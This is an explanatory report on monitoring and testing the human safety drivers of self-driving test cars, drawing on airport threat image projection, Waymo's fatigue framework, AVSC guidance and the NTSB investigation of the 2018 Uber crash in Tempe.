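Airport security goes further than aviation training by staging events during real work. Baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, which makes them more likely to miss one. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a weapon to the picture of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they suspect a prohibited item, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was one it had added. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

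The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for people monitoring radar. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, explains that false images keep officers searching by making threats seem more common. In an experiment with simulated video surveillance, described in FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), people failed to detect about 45% of threats correctly when only two occurred in two hours. A researcher suggested that guards could improve through repetition.

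*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examines how well the false images measure a screener's performance. The data cover four years at one European airport, with 728 screeners and about 1.2 million false images, which the machines were set to add to 2.9% of bags. The researchers checked the scores against the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners.

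Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those who were better at spotting false images found it more often. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the false-image score. If one screener passes 79% of the time, a screener who scores one standard deviation higher would pass about 85% of the time.

A screener's score was reliable only if it was based on many false images. Depending on the half-year, Buser and colleagues needed between 93 and 189 images per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 80% if a poor score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 images. This was feasible at the airport, where an average screener saw 345 in six months. A safety driver who did one drill every three months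 would take about 23 years to complete 93 drills.

Scores also rose over the four years, until the average screener was detecting more than 90% of the false images. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues found that people did better on false images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

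All of this supports threat image projection as a measurement, but gives less support to the claim that it improves detection. Every screener in the study worked with false images, so Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without them.

The airport method can also measure how performance changes during a shift, which an ordinary drill can't do. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss screening-research centre, describes a study that used false images to do this. When the workload was high, the detection rate fell by 2% in the first ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on.

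### Whether the airport method could work in a car

A screener who misses a false gun on a screen loses only a good score, but a real steering fault changes where a real car goes. AVSC states that companies should never conduct fault-injection evaluations on public roads. It gives no reason, but the most obvious one is that a safety driver who fails the test could hit someone.

Staged faults can add a lot of risk. In the earlier example, a vehicle has one genuine dangerous failure every 10,000 miles and crashes every 500,000 miles because its safety driver misses 2% of these failures. If the company also staged one equally dangerous fault every 100 miles, there would be 100 staged faults for every genuine one. Even if the practice cut the driver's misses to 0.2%, the vehicle would crash about once every 50,000 miles, ten times as often as before. The driver's miss probability would have to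 fall to about one in 5,000 to keep crashes from becoming more frequent.

A company could remove much of the danger by using a mild fault and cancelling it automatically after half a second, but the cancelling system would have to work every time. The driver's response could also cause a crash, for example by braking hard with a van close behind. And a driver who knew about the drills might hesitate in a real failure, expecting the car to correct itself.

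Buser and colleagues describe a related problem at airports, where a screener may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the machine has indicated that it contains no false image. They recommend frequent covert tests with real items partly for this reason.

Another option is a harmless signal, such as an artificial hazard on a display that the driver acknowledges by pressing a button, as volunteers did in the simulator experiments on vigilance. Like those experiments, this would test only whether the driver notices the signal, and it might draw attention away from a real hazard. CREST also cautions that fields other than baggage screening may not yet be able to make staged targets look real enough. A symbol on a windscreen looks nothing like a car starting to pull out in front of a cyclist, so a driver could become very good at spotting the symbol without getting any better at spotting the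 car.

AVSC allows supervised assessments of basic and defensive driving on public roads. A trainer can therefore ride along and score the takeovers that happen naturally, but should leave staged faults to a simulator or closed course. A company can sensibly borrow the airport practice of hiding many randomly timed events in long periods of routine work and recording the results automatically.

### Testing surprise, variety and late-shift performance

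Drivers are hard to surprise when they have to go somewhere special for a drill. One solution is to make the visits routine and usually uneventful, as most shifts are. Safety drivers could supervise a simulated car for two hours every three months, with a dangerous fault in only a quarter of the sessions, chosen at random. Faults would still be far more frequent than on the road, but much less frequent than in a typical experiment. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, for example, drivers faced two takeovers in each four-minute drive, and the car announced both.

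Each fault should differ from the ones the driver has practised, and should vary between colleagues, because drivers may tell each other what to expect. One driver's car might steer left on a straight road, another's might steer right on a bend, and a third's might fail to brake for a pedestrian. Every session should also include some unusual but correct behaviour by the car, so that the company can count needless takeovers. Varying the faults makes individual scores harder to compare, since some faults are easier to catch than others. If the faults are assigned at random, these differences tend to even out in the average for a large crew, but they can still distort one driver's score.

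To test performance late in a shift, the company could randomly stage half of the faults 10 minutes into the session and the other half at 110 minutes. If drivers missed 5% of the early faults and 20% of the late ones, the company would have found a decline that a single early fault on a test track could not reveal, and it would have good reason to shorten its shifts.

Such a programme would produce little data for the time it took. A crew of 100 safety drivers would spend 800 hours a year in the simulator and face about 100 dangerous faults, an average of one each. That is enough to detect a large problem across the crew, but far too few to rank individuals or prove that any of them is exceptionally reliable. The company could get more from the same hours by using the session as the test before refresher training, so that a driver who missed a fault could practise responding to it the same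 day.

Drivers might also behave differently in a simulator, either watching more closely because the session could be a test or relaxing because nothing can hurt them. The company could check by comparing how often drivers look away from the road in the simulator and on an ordinary shift.

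## Monitoring attention and performance during testing

Even with a simulator session every three months, a safety driver would face only about one staged fault a year. The same driver might spend a thousand hours that year supervising a car on public roads. Cameras and vehicle logs can record all those hours, so a company can learn much more from them than from drills about how its drivers behave during routine testing.

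### State, behaviour and results

A company can monitor a driver's state, behaviour or results, and each kind of monitoring has its own blind spot.

| What the company monitors | Examples | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Gaze, head position, eyelid closure | Drowsiness or looking away, before anything goes wrong | Whether the driver understands what is happening on the road |
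| Behaviour | Phone use, hand position | Broken rules, and hands too far from the controls | A driver who obeys every rule while daydreaming |
| Results | Late, missed and needless takeovers | Slow responses and poor judgement, whatever the cause | Lapses that did no harm because the car was driving correctly |

Phone use is worth monitoring because it can take up the whole time available for a takeover. Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, had 14 people ride in a self-steering car on a test track while doing various tasks. When they typed on a phone at 30 km/h, they looked up at the road only about once every five seconds, which is longer than the three seconds before the car and the cyclist would meet in the street example from the first section. Reaction times also depended on the task, even though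 a sound signalled when to take over.

Hand position can be hard to measure. Tesla owners quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained that the car gave reminders to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there. One said the car had not detected any pressure on the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver's hands might avoid this problem.

Results matter most, but they take the most work to interpret. A vehicle log lists every takeover without showing which ones came late or were unnecessary. To find out, engineers have to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Missed failures are harder to find because there may be no takeover in the log, so the company has to search its recordings for moments when the car came too close to something and the driver did nothing.

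Results also accumulate slowly, because a safety driver may encounter only about two dangerous failures a year once the car has improved. A camera can estimate the driver's state every second, so companies have a strong incentive to rely on it.

AVSC recommends that companies monitor and record the driver's state and, depending on the system under test, provide real-time warnings about alertness, gaze, head position and hands. A company without such warnings should periodically review trip recordings, which Uber seldom did before its fatal crash in 2018.

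### How a camera produces an attention score

Engineers have three main ways to estimate a driver's state. Electrodes can measure brain or heart activity but are intrusive. Software can look for signs of drowsiness in how someone steers, but this is little use when the car is steering itself. The remaining option is a camera facing the driver.

*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* combines such a camera with the sensors that the car uses to find other road users. Its method has five steps:

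1. An infrared camera films the driver. Software finds the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw, and uses them to calculate which way the head is turned.
2. Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, locate vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side.
3. The software compares the direction of the driver's head with the direction of each object. Objects near the centre of the driver's view count fully, and those slightly further out count half.
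4. It calculates what percentage of the vehicles and of the pedestrians the driver faced.
5. A clustering algorithm called K-means puts laps with similar percentages together and divides them into "regular" and "low" attention.

Seven people took turns as the safety driver over 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The researchers focused on a T-junction where the car turned into a busy street. They rated attention as regular on 15 laps and low on 10. All seven drivers had a regular rating on their first lap, and five had at least one low rating later. The researchers think the drivers were becoming complacent, though one person who did seven laps accounts for half of the low ratings.

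The study gives no accuracy figure because the researchers had no independent record of who was paying attention. K-means divides data into a preset number of groups, so it would have labelled some laps "low" even if everyone had watched the road perfectly.

The drivers may also have had a good reason to look at fewer objects on later laps. The system had no map, so it weighted parked cars the same as moving ones, and pedestrians on the pavement the same as those crossing the road. On one lap rated low, the driver faced 58% of the pedestrian detections but only 6% of the vehicle detections. If most of those vehicles were parked, the driver may have been supervising well.

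The system also does not account for drowsiness or eye movements, so a driver could glance down at a phone without moving their head and the score would hardly change.

A more accurate system could still produce many false alarms, because dangerous drowsiness should be rare in a well-run crew. Suppose safety drivers are dangerously drowsy in 1% of their working minutes, and a system detects 90% of those minutes but wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 minutes, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Drivers who get more than two false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore them all. A company choosing a system should therefore ask for both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, and check them on its own drivers, including at night. AVSC wants companies to use mature monitoring technology and test it before relying on it on public roads.

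### Drivers who look but do not act

People can look straight at a hazard and fail to do anything about it, so even a perfect eye tracker could not show that a safety driver would respond to one.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on a test track with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each supervised a car that followed another vehicle very reliably for half an hour. The vehicle in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it. In two of the three experiments, the participant's car would not brake for the obstacle. Of the 76 drivers in those experiments, 21 (28%) crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

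The researchers had told all of the drivers to supervise the car, and some had also had a classroom lesson about a week earlier on the car's specific limitations. Drivers who looked away for too long got a reminder, and one version of the reminder also required them to hold the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor the lesson prevented the crashes.

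Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle. In terms of the five steps of a takeover, the drivers noticed the situation but did not predict that the car would fail. A gaze-based score measures only whether drivers notice the situation, so these drivers would have received the highest score despite crashing.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes another mechanism that may contribute. When people steer, their eyes guide their hands. Automated steering breaks that link, so looking at an obstacle no longer leads as directly to steering around it.

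The 28% figure does not apply directly to safety drivers. With only 76 people, the true rate for drivers like these could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. Any contact counted as a crash, and some people might reasonably choose to hit a rubbish bag rather than swerve. Professional safety drivers are also probably more likely to expect a failure. However, these drivers came to trust the automation too much after it drove well for half an hour, and a safety driver may see it drive well for months.

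Gaze data is still useful. *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* compared 24 ways of estimating distraction from drivers' glances in everyday driving, and found that the length of the current glance away from the road was a good predictor of crash risk. A driver who is looking elsewhere can't notice a hazard, so a bad gaze score is a good reason to intervene, although a driver with a good score may still fail to respond.

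More detailed measurements may do better. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) searched recordings of 54 drivers from the test-track experiments for signs, before the obstacle appeared, of who would crash. Three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road ahead too little, keeping the gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, and responding slowly to attention reminders. An algorithm combining all three was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. It might be less accurate for other drivers on other roads, because all 54 faced much the same event on the same track.

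Rewarding drivers for a high eyes-on-road percentage is risky because they could raise their score by staring straight ahead, which is one of the patterns associated with crashing. An erratic gaze may be a bad sign too. In a simulator study of 75 drivers reported by Louw (2016), those who crashed in the first critical event had looked around erratically. Simulated fog and extra tasks changed where drivers first looked, but not how many crashed.

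### Waymo's fatigue framework

Waymo has published the most detailed account of how a company might manage tired safety drivers. Favaro and colleagues describe a framework of 20 countermeasures in five groups. Co-author Trent Victor had led the Volvo experiments. The framework deals mainly with fatigue and only incidentally with distraction or complacency.

Safety drivers can be fatigued from lack of sleep or from the task itself. A driver who slept for four hours starts the shift fatigued, while a well-rested driver can become fatigued during a monotonous drive. When both kinds of fatigue are present, their effects add up. A company needs to know which kind a driver has, because a short break may relieve monotony but will not replace a night's sleep.

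In training, safety drivers learn what causes fatigue, how to recognise it and what to do about it. Favaro and colleagues want the same training for everyone involved in operating the vehicles, including engineers and support staff. Drivers also report which measures work.

**Self-reports.** Drivers fill in a short online survey when they start or resume supervising. They rate how sleepy they have felt over the previous five minutes on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). A driver who reports level 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or above should consider an extra break and then fill in the survey again. If the break hasn't helped, a supervisor may step in or give the driver other work.

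An automated system watches the driver's eyes and head in real time. If it detects fatigue, it can alert the driver with a tone, a flashing light and a vibrating seat. It can also send live video to several trained raters, who independently rate the driver's drowsiness. The raters also check every driver periodically, and they don't know which videos the system has flagged, so a flag can't influence their judgement. If they confirm severe fatigue, a supervisor contacts the driver and may arrange for someone to collect the driver and the car.

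The raters use a five-level scale. A "moderately drowsy" driver may rub their face or move restlessly, and a "very drowsy" one may close their eyes for two seconds or longer. In the street example, the safety driver has only two seconds to start braking, so a company that waits for long eye closures before acting waits until the driver could already miss a failure completely.

To stay engaged, drivers can comment on the car's driving or label what they see. If they haven't interacted with the car for a while, software may play a spoken question about the driving conditions, which they answer by pressing a button on the steering wheel. A missed answer can trigger another question, and a second miss can prompt a call from support staff. Drivers may ignore any question when they need to focus on the road. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge research showing that the benefit of such tasks is short-lived,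 so the software plays questions more often when the drive is monotonous.

Response times to these questions might also help measure attention. Slow responses to reminders were one of the warning signs in the test-track recordings, so a driver who takes longer and longer to answer may need a break even if the camera detects nothing wrong.

The same group of measures includes a second alert if the driver does nothing after the first, since they may not have noticed that they are now in control. For example, a driver might knock the accelerator when the car hits a pothole and accidentally switch off the automated driving system.

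**Adaptive scheduling.** When shifts have to change, start times move later from one day to the next rather than earlier, because people tend to sleep better that way. Drivers can take extra breaks whenever they need them, and supervisors can offer breaks to drivers who seem tired. Employers can also move tired drivers to work off the road.

Favaro and colleagues give no measurements of how well these methods work. They do not report how often drivers reached level 6, how closely the raters agreed, how many automated alarms were false or whether drivers missed fewer failures. They say Waymo concluded from ten years of data that education and monitoring were not enough without active engagement, but they do not publish the data. They also acknowledge that most research on these methods comes from tasks other than supervising an automated vehicle.

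The framework's precautions are therefore sensible, but their effects remain unknown, at least to outsiders. A company with many safety drivers could measure some of these effects cheaply. For instance, it could switch the spoken questions on for a random half of its shifts and compare how often drivers' eyes closed for more than a second between the two halves.

### Breaks and shift limits

As a baseline, AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. Companies should adjust this for how difficult the roads are, how mature the system is and how much rest the driver has had since the last shift. Drivers should also feel free to stop whenever they need to.

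Two hours may be too long for some people. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested 59 people in three simulator studies. Each person drove manually for about 48 minutes and supervised a simulated self-driving car for another 48 minutes, in random order. Participants in the third study listened to music of their choice during both drives.

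| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 (music) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska score after driving manually | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Karolinska score after supervising | 6.9 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Slow rolling eye movements while driving manually | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slow rolling eye movements while supervising | 14.5 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

Slow rolling eye movements are a sign that someone is starting to fall asleep. In the two studies without music, the average participant took less than an hour to pass Waymo's threshold for considering a break. Participants in these studies also had more than twice as many lapses in a reaction test after supervising as after driving. Participants who listened to music showed no such difference, but they were different people, so this is only weak evidence that music helps. AVSC allows a radio only if it doesn't distract the driver or drown out the car's alerts.

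The participants were not professional safety drivers and slept only about six hours a night on average. A rested professional on a busy street would probably stay alert longer. But plenty of working adults sleep that little, and Flynn-Evans and colleagues found that supervising brought out tiredness that was less obvious when the same people drove manually. A safety driver who feels fine driving to work may therefore be too tired to supervise.

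AVSC admits that there is little research on how long a safety driver's whole shift should be. It suggests borrowing limits from American rules for other jobs: eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, ten hours for air traffic controllers, ten or eleven hours of driving for bus and lorry drivers, and twelve hours for train crews.

These limits are a weak guide because lorry drivers steer all day, which gives them some protection against the passive fatigue of monitoring. A company that allowed eleven hours a day with a short break every two hours could follow AVSC's advice and still have very tired safety drivers. It would do better to set a separate, much lower limit on time spent supervising and fill the rest of the shift with manual driving, vehicle checks and reports. Companies can do this easily if they follow AVSC's advice to cover these activities separately in their policies.

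A company could also use its own data to set a limit on how long drivers supervise without a break. If long eye closures become twice as common after 70 minutes of supervising, for example, drivers should swap or stop before then. The company will need to recheck the limit as the car improves.

### Whether a second person is enough

AVSC recommends at least two people on board during early testing, so that one can concentrate on safety while the other watches the computer system and takes notes. It wants each person to have clearly defined tasks and both to be free to raise any concern.

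Waymo also uses pairs, particularly for new drivers, but Favaro and colleagues argue that a second person is not a sufficient guard against fatigue. Their reasons come from observation and from discussions with safety drivers:

- The second person sits beside the driver and faces forward, so he or she has a poor view of the driver's face. Other tasks can also get in the way of noticing fatigue.
- Drivers took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report colleagues they liked. They also tended to time their extra breaks to suit the other person.
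- Responsibility became diffuse. Drivers assumed that they were fine until their colleague said otherwise, and so paid less attention to their own fatigue.
- The second person gets tired too, especially if his or her only job is to watch the driver.

Passengers can also distract the driver. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* uses recordings of groups riding in a Tesla, and suggests that passengers contributed to drivers' confusion about whether Autopilot was on. These were ordinary passengers with no assigned tasks, so a trained crew should do better.

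Waymo's reasons are plausible, but they show only that a second person can fail to notice fatigue, not that one person is as safe as two. Favaro and colleagues do not compare how often single drivers and pairs missed a failure. A company also saves a salary by sending out one person instead of two. Besides spotting fatigue, a colleague can help by taking over the note-taking, pointing out a cyclist, or swapping seats after an hour.

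The timing of AVSC's recommendation is also questionable because it covers only early testing, and staying alert gets harder as the car improves. It would be safer to keep two people in the car throughout testing, point a camera at the driver's face and schedule each person's breaks separately, so nobody has to ask for one in front of a colleague.

### Punishment and honest reporting

Self-reports can reveal fatigue that a camera misses, but only if drivers answer honestly. Suppose drivers in a crew become dangerously sleepy on 100 shifts a month and report 60 of them. The company then starts to discipline drivers who report fatigue often, and reports fall to 10. Drivers now keep working through 90 of these shifts a month without telling anyone, while managers may think the problem has nearly disappeared.

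Favaro and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the sleepiness survey out of performance assessments. Formal drowsiness ratings come only from the cameras and the human raters. The framework also includes anonymous surveys and several ways to raise a concern, for drivers who would rather not talk to their supervisor. Giving tired drivers other work lets them admit fatigue without losing the rest of their shift.

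The protection is incomplete because the employer may restrict or suspend a driver's permission to operate the vehicles if fatigue keeps recurring and support does not help. This rule is reasonable, since someone who repeatedly falls asleep should not supervise a prototype. But drivers will know about it, and some may report level 5 when they feel like a 7. Waymo's safety drivers also work for partner companies, so a promise from Waymo does little to protect them unless those companies keep it too.

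AVSC points out that American law treats breaks of up to about 20 minutes as paid working time, so a driver should not lose money by taking one. But a driver the company sends home might lose pay, which would in effect penalize drivers for telling the truth. To avoid this, the company should pay them for the whole shift.

Deliberate rule-breaking is different, because drivers would soon stop following AVSC's ban on safety drivers using personal devices if a company ignored phone use. Even then, managers should ask why the driver picked up the phone. Favaro and colleagues note that tired drivers often look for something else to do to stay awake. If a company punishes the phone use without looking at the driver's schedule, the driver could stop using the phone but fall asleep instead.

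The company can check whether drivers are hiding fatigue by comparing the monthly number of self-reports with the number of times its human raters see a drowsy driver. If both fall, drivers are probably more alert. If self-reports fall but the raters see as much drowsiness as before, drivers have probably stopped reporting it.

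## The 2018 Tempe crash and the oversight of the safety driver

Recordings of safety drivers help only if somebody watches them. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was alone at the wheel, and a camera was recording her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months investigating the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the crash and shows how hiring, training and supervision worked for the safety driver involved.

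### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and travelling at about 44 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
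| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the software predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds off braking and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
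| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The driver's steering disengages the system | Steers left at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

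Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the car would brake firmly only if that could still prevent the collision. By then firm braking could not prevent it, so the system gave the safety driver a fifth of a second's warning and planned a gentle slowdown.

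An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would hardly have helped, since the safety driver looked up almost immediately afterwards anyway and took about a second to start steering. A useful alert would have had to come earlier, while the software still placed Herzberg outside the car's path. The driver could respond to a warning, but her job required her to act without one. About 19 minutes before the crash, she had taken over within three seconds of an alert that the system was disengaging.

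### Where she was looking

Before the crash, the car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, not counting stops. The safety driver spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel a third of a mile. It happened one lap earlier, on the same stretch of road as the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

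The NTSB concluded that the safety driver was looking at her phone, although the phone was out of view of the camera in the car. The camera had filmed her placing a phone in the console before the drive, and according to a streaming company's records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

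Investigators found no evidence that the safety driver was fatigued or impaired, although nobody tested her for drugs. They also ruled out inexperience and ignorance of the system. She failed at the first step of a takeover, noticing the situation, because she wasn't paying attention, which is one of the three causes of a miss described at the start.

### Selection and training

Uber's hiring standards were low. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, applicants aged 23 or over needed one year of driving experience and could have up to three minor traffic violations in the previous three years. Uber also interviewed applicants, checked for a criminal record and gave them a written driving test. The safety driver, who was 44 at the time of the crash, had two speeding violations in the three years before Uber hired her in June 2017. She had no reportable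 crashes.

Stricter standards of the same kind might not have excluded her. She had considerable driving experience, so AVSC's later three-year minimum would have made no difference. Nothing in the process tested how well she could sustain attention, but even a good test of that might have missed the problem, because a driver who can keep watching when asked to may not choose to when nobody is checking.

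The safety driver's training was more thorough. It lasted three weeks and included written and driving tests and time on the road with a mentor. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also taught them to keep their hands just above the wheel and their foot over the brake. By the time of the crash, she had spent 152 hours supervising a car in automated mode and had completed the Tempe route 73 times.

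The course therefore covered almost exactly the hazard that she later missed. More practice at spotting pedestrians would have done little to help someone who wasn't looking. It would have mattered more whether drivers knew that the software made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks, because drivers routinely encountered them.

The initial course included exercises with dummies, which were a kind of drill. The safety driver later attended some recurrent classes. After the crash, an outside review advised Uber to add proficiency testing and recurrent training, and Uber's own review called for refresher training and adequate pass/fail criteria. An announced drill would probably not have revealed her problem, because few people would watch television during a test. A long, usually uneventful session might have been more likely to reveal it, but only if she had come to treat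 it like an ordinary shift.

### Recordings that managers rarely checked

Uber banned drivers from using phones at the wheel, and posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe reminded them of the rule. Trainers went through it in the safety driver's first week. She signed a general agreement to follow the company's driver policies, though the NTSB found no record that she had signed the phone policy itself.

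Uber said that managers checked the video at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. It could not document how often they happened. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of this driver before the crash. Uber had given her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures whether a driver is watching the road.

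Managers had good reason to check on drivers more often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. The stated penalty was dismissal, but Uber dismissed only nine and retrained the other nine. Because most checks followed a report, the figure doesn't indicate how many drivers were using phones undetected, but it does show that Uber knew about the problem before Herzberg's death.

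Random checks would have taken supervisors little time. If a supervisor had looked at five random moments from the crash trip, there was about an 87% chance that at least one would have shown the driver looking down. One glance down would have proved little, since she might have been using the tablet, but it would have given the supervisor a reason to watch more of the recording. Tempe had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, so checking five moments per driver each week would have meant about 80 short clips for each supervisor.

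Such checks would have prevented this crash only if she had done the same thing on earlier trips. The gaze figures cover a single trip, so they don't show whether she had. A system that warned her immediately would not have relied on someone catching her on an earlier trip.

### From two people to one

When the safety driver in the Tempe crash started at Uber, the company put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, put two people in each car.

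The NTSB accepted that the tablet made it easier to record events, but pointed out that the driver now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. The change also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg, or whose presence might have reminded the driver to watch.

A second operator can easily miss a colleague's fatigue, as Waymo found, but is much more likely to notice a colleague watching a television show. Removing the second operator also weakened Uber's video checks. Managers relied largely on reports of misconduct to decide whose recordings to watch, but the person best placed to make a report was no longer in the car, and nobody ever reported the driver involved in the crash.

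### The Volvo's own warning and braking functions

The standard XC90 can warn its driver of an impending collision with a pedestrian and brake automatically. Uber's system switched these functions off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its warning and braking functions switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the automatic braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 cases and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created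 the crash with a dummy, a standard XC90 also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

The warning alone might have prevented the collision. It would have sounded when the car was about 50 metres away, and the car needed about 21 metres to stop, so the safety driver would have had 1.4 seconds to start braking hard. With both functions off and Uber's own braking restricted, the safety driver was the main safeguard in an emergency.

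### What the NTSB concluded

NTSB named an individual failure as the probable cause: the safety driver did not monitor the road or the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed three organisational failures at Uber as contributing factors:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of safety drivers
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with automation complacency

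The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Uber's self-driving division assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers ineffectively, and did too little to keep them from becoming complacent about the automation. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations filled that role without any experience in safety management. The NTSB also listed two other contributing factors: Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed, crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

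Although the probable cause was one person's behaviour, the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require safety assessments from companies before testing and to evaluate those assessments, including how the companies monitor drivers' engagement. It asked Arizona to require an application explaining how a company would manage inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the application before issuing a permit. It asked the association of state motor-vehicle authorities to encourage other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up the formal safety management system it had already started.

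### Uber's changes and the prosecution

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph, with several changes:

- two people in every car, with the driver responsible only for supervising and taking over
- a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor
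- at least 30 hours of instruction before operating a test car, with annual recertification
- no more than four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two
- a separate phone policy for each driver to sign
- Volvo's warning and braking functions left on, and no more action suppression

The camera addresses this crash most directly. In the last three minutes alone, the driver had looked down seven times for at least three seconds each time, so its chime would probably have sounded before she reached Herzberg. The limit on driving hours would have made no difference, because she had been driving for only about 45 minutes. The NTSB said the changes to oversight began to address the deficiencies, but it did not measure whether they made drivers more reliable.

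Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Would a better driver have prevented the death?

An attentive driver would have had enough time to stop. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away and Herzberg was entering the next lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. This limit seems cautious, because with a stopping distance of about 21 metres, the driver could have waited roughly 2.6 seconds before braking.

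Visibility was probably good enough too. Herzberg appears in the car's video only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found it much brighter than it looks in the video. In a re-creation, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. That test was easier than the real task, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there.

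Even after seeing Herzberg, the driver would have had to realise that the car would not brake for her, and Uber expected drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. Some drivers in the Volvo test-track experiments were watching the road and still trusted the car for too long. An attentive driver would therefore probably, but not certainly, have prevented Herzberg's death or reduced the force of the impact.

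To perform better, the safety driver needed to do little more than watch the road. This required only ordinary ability, and nothing suggests that she lacked it. A company that responded to the crash by hiring more skilful drivers would therefore not address the problem.

### Did Uber's arrangements make the lapse likely?

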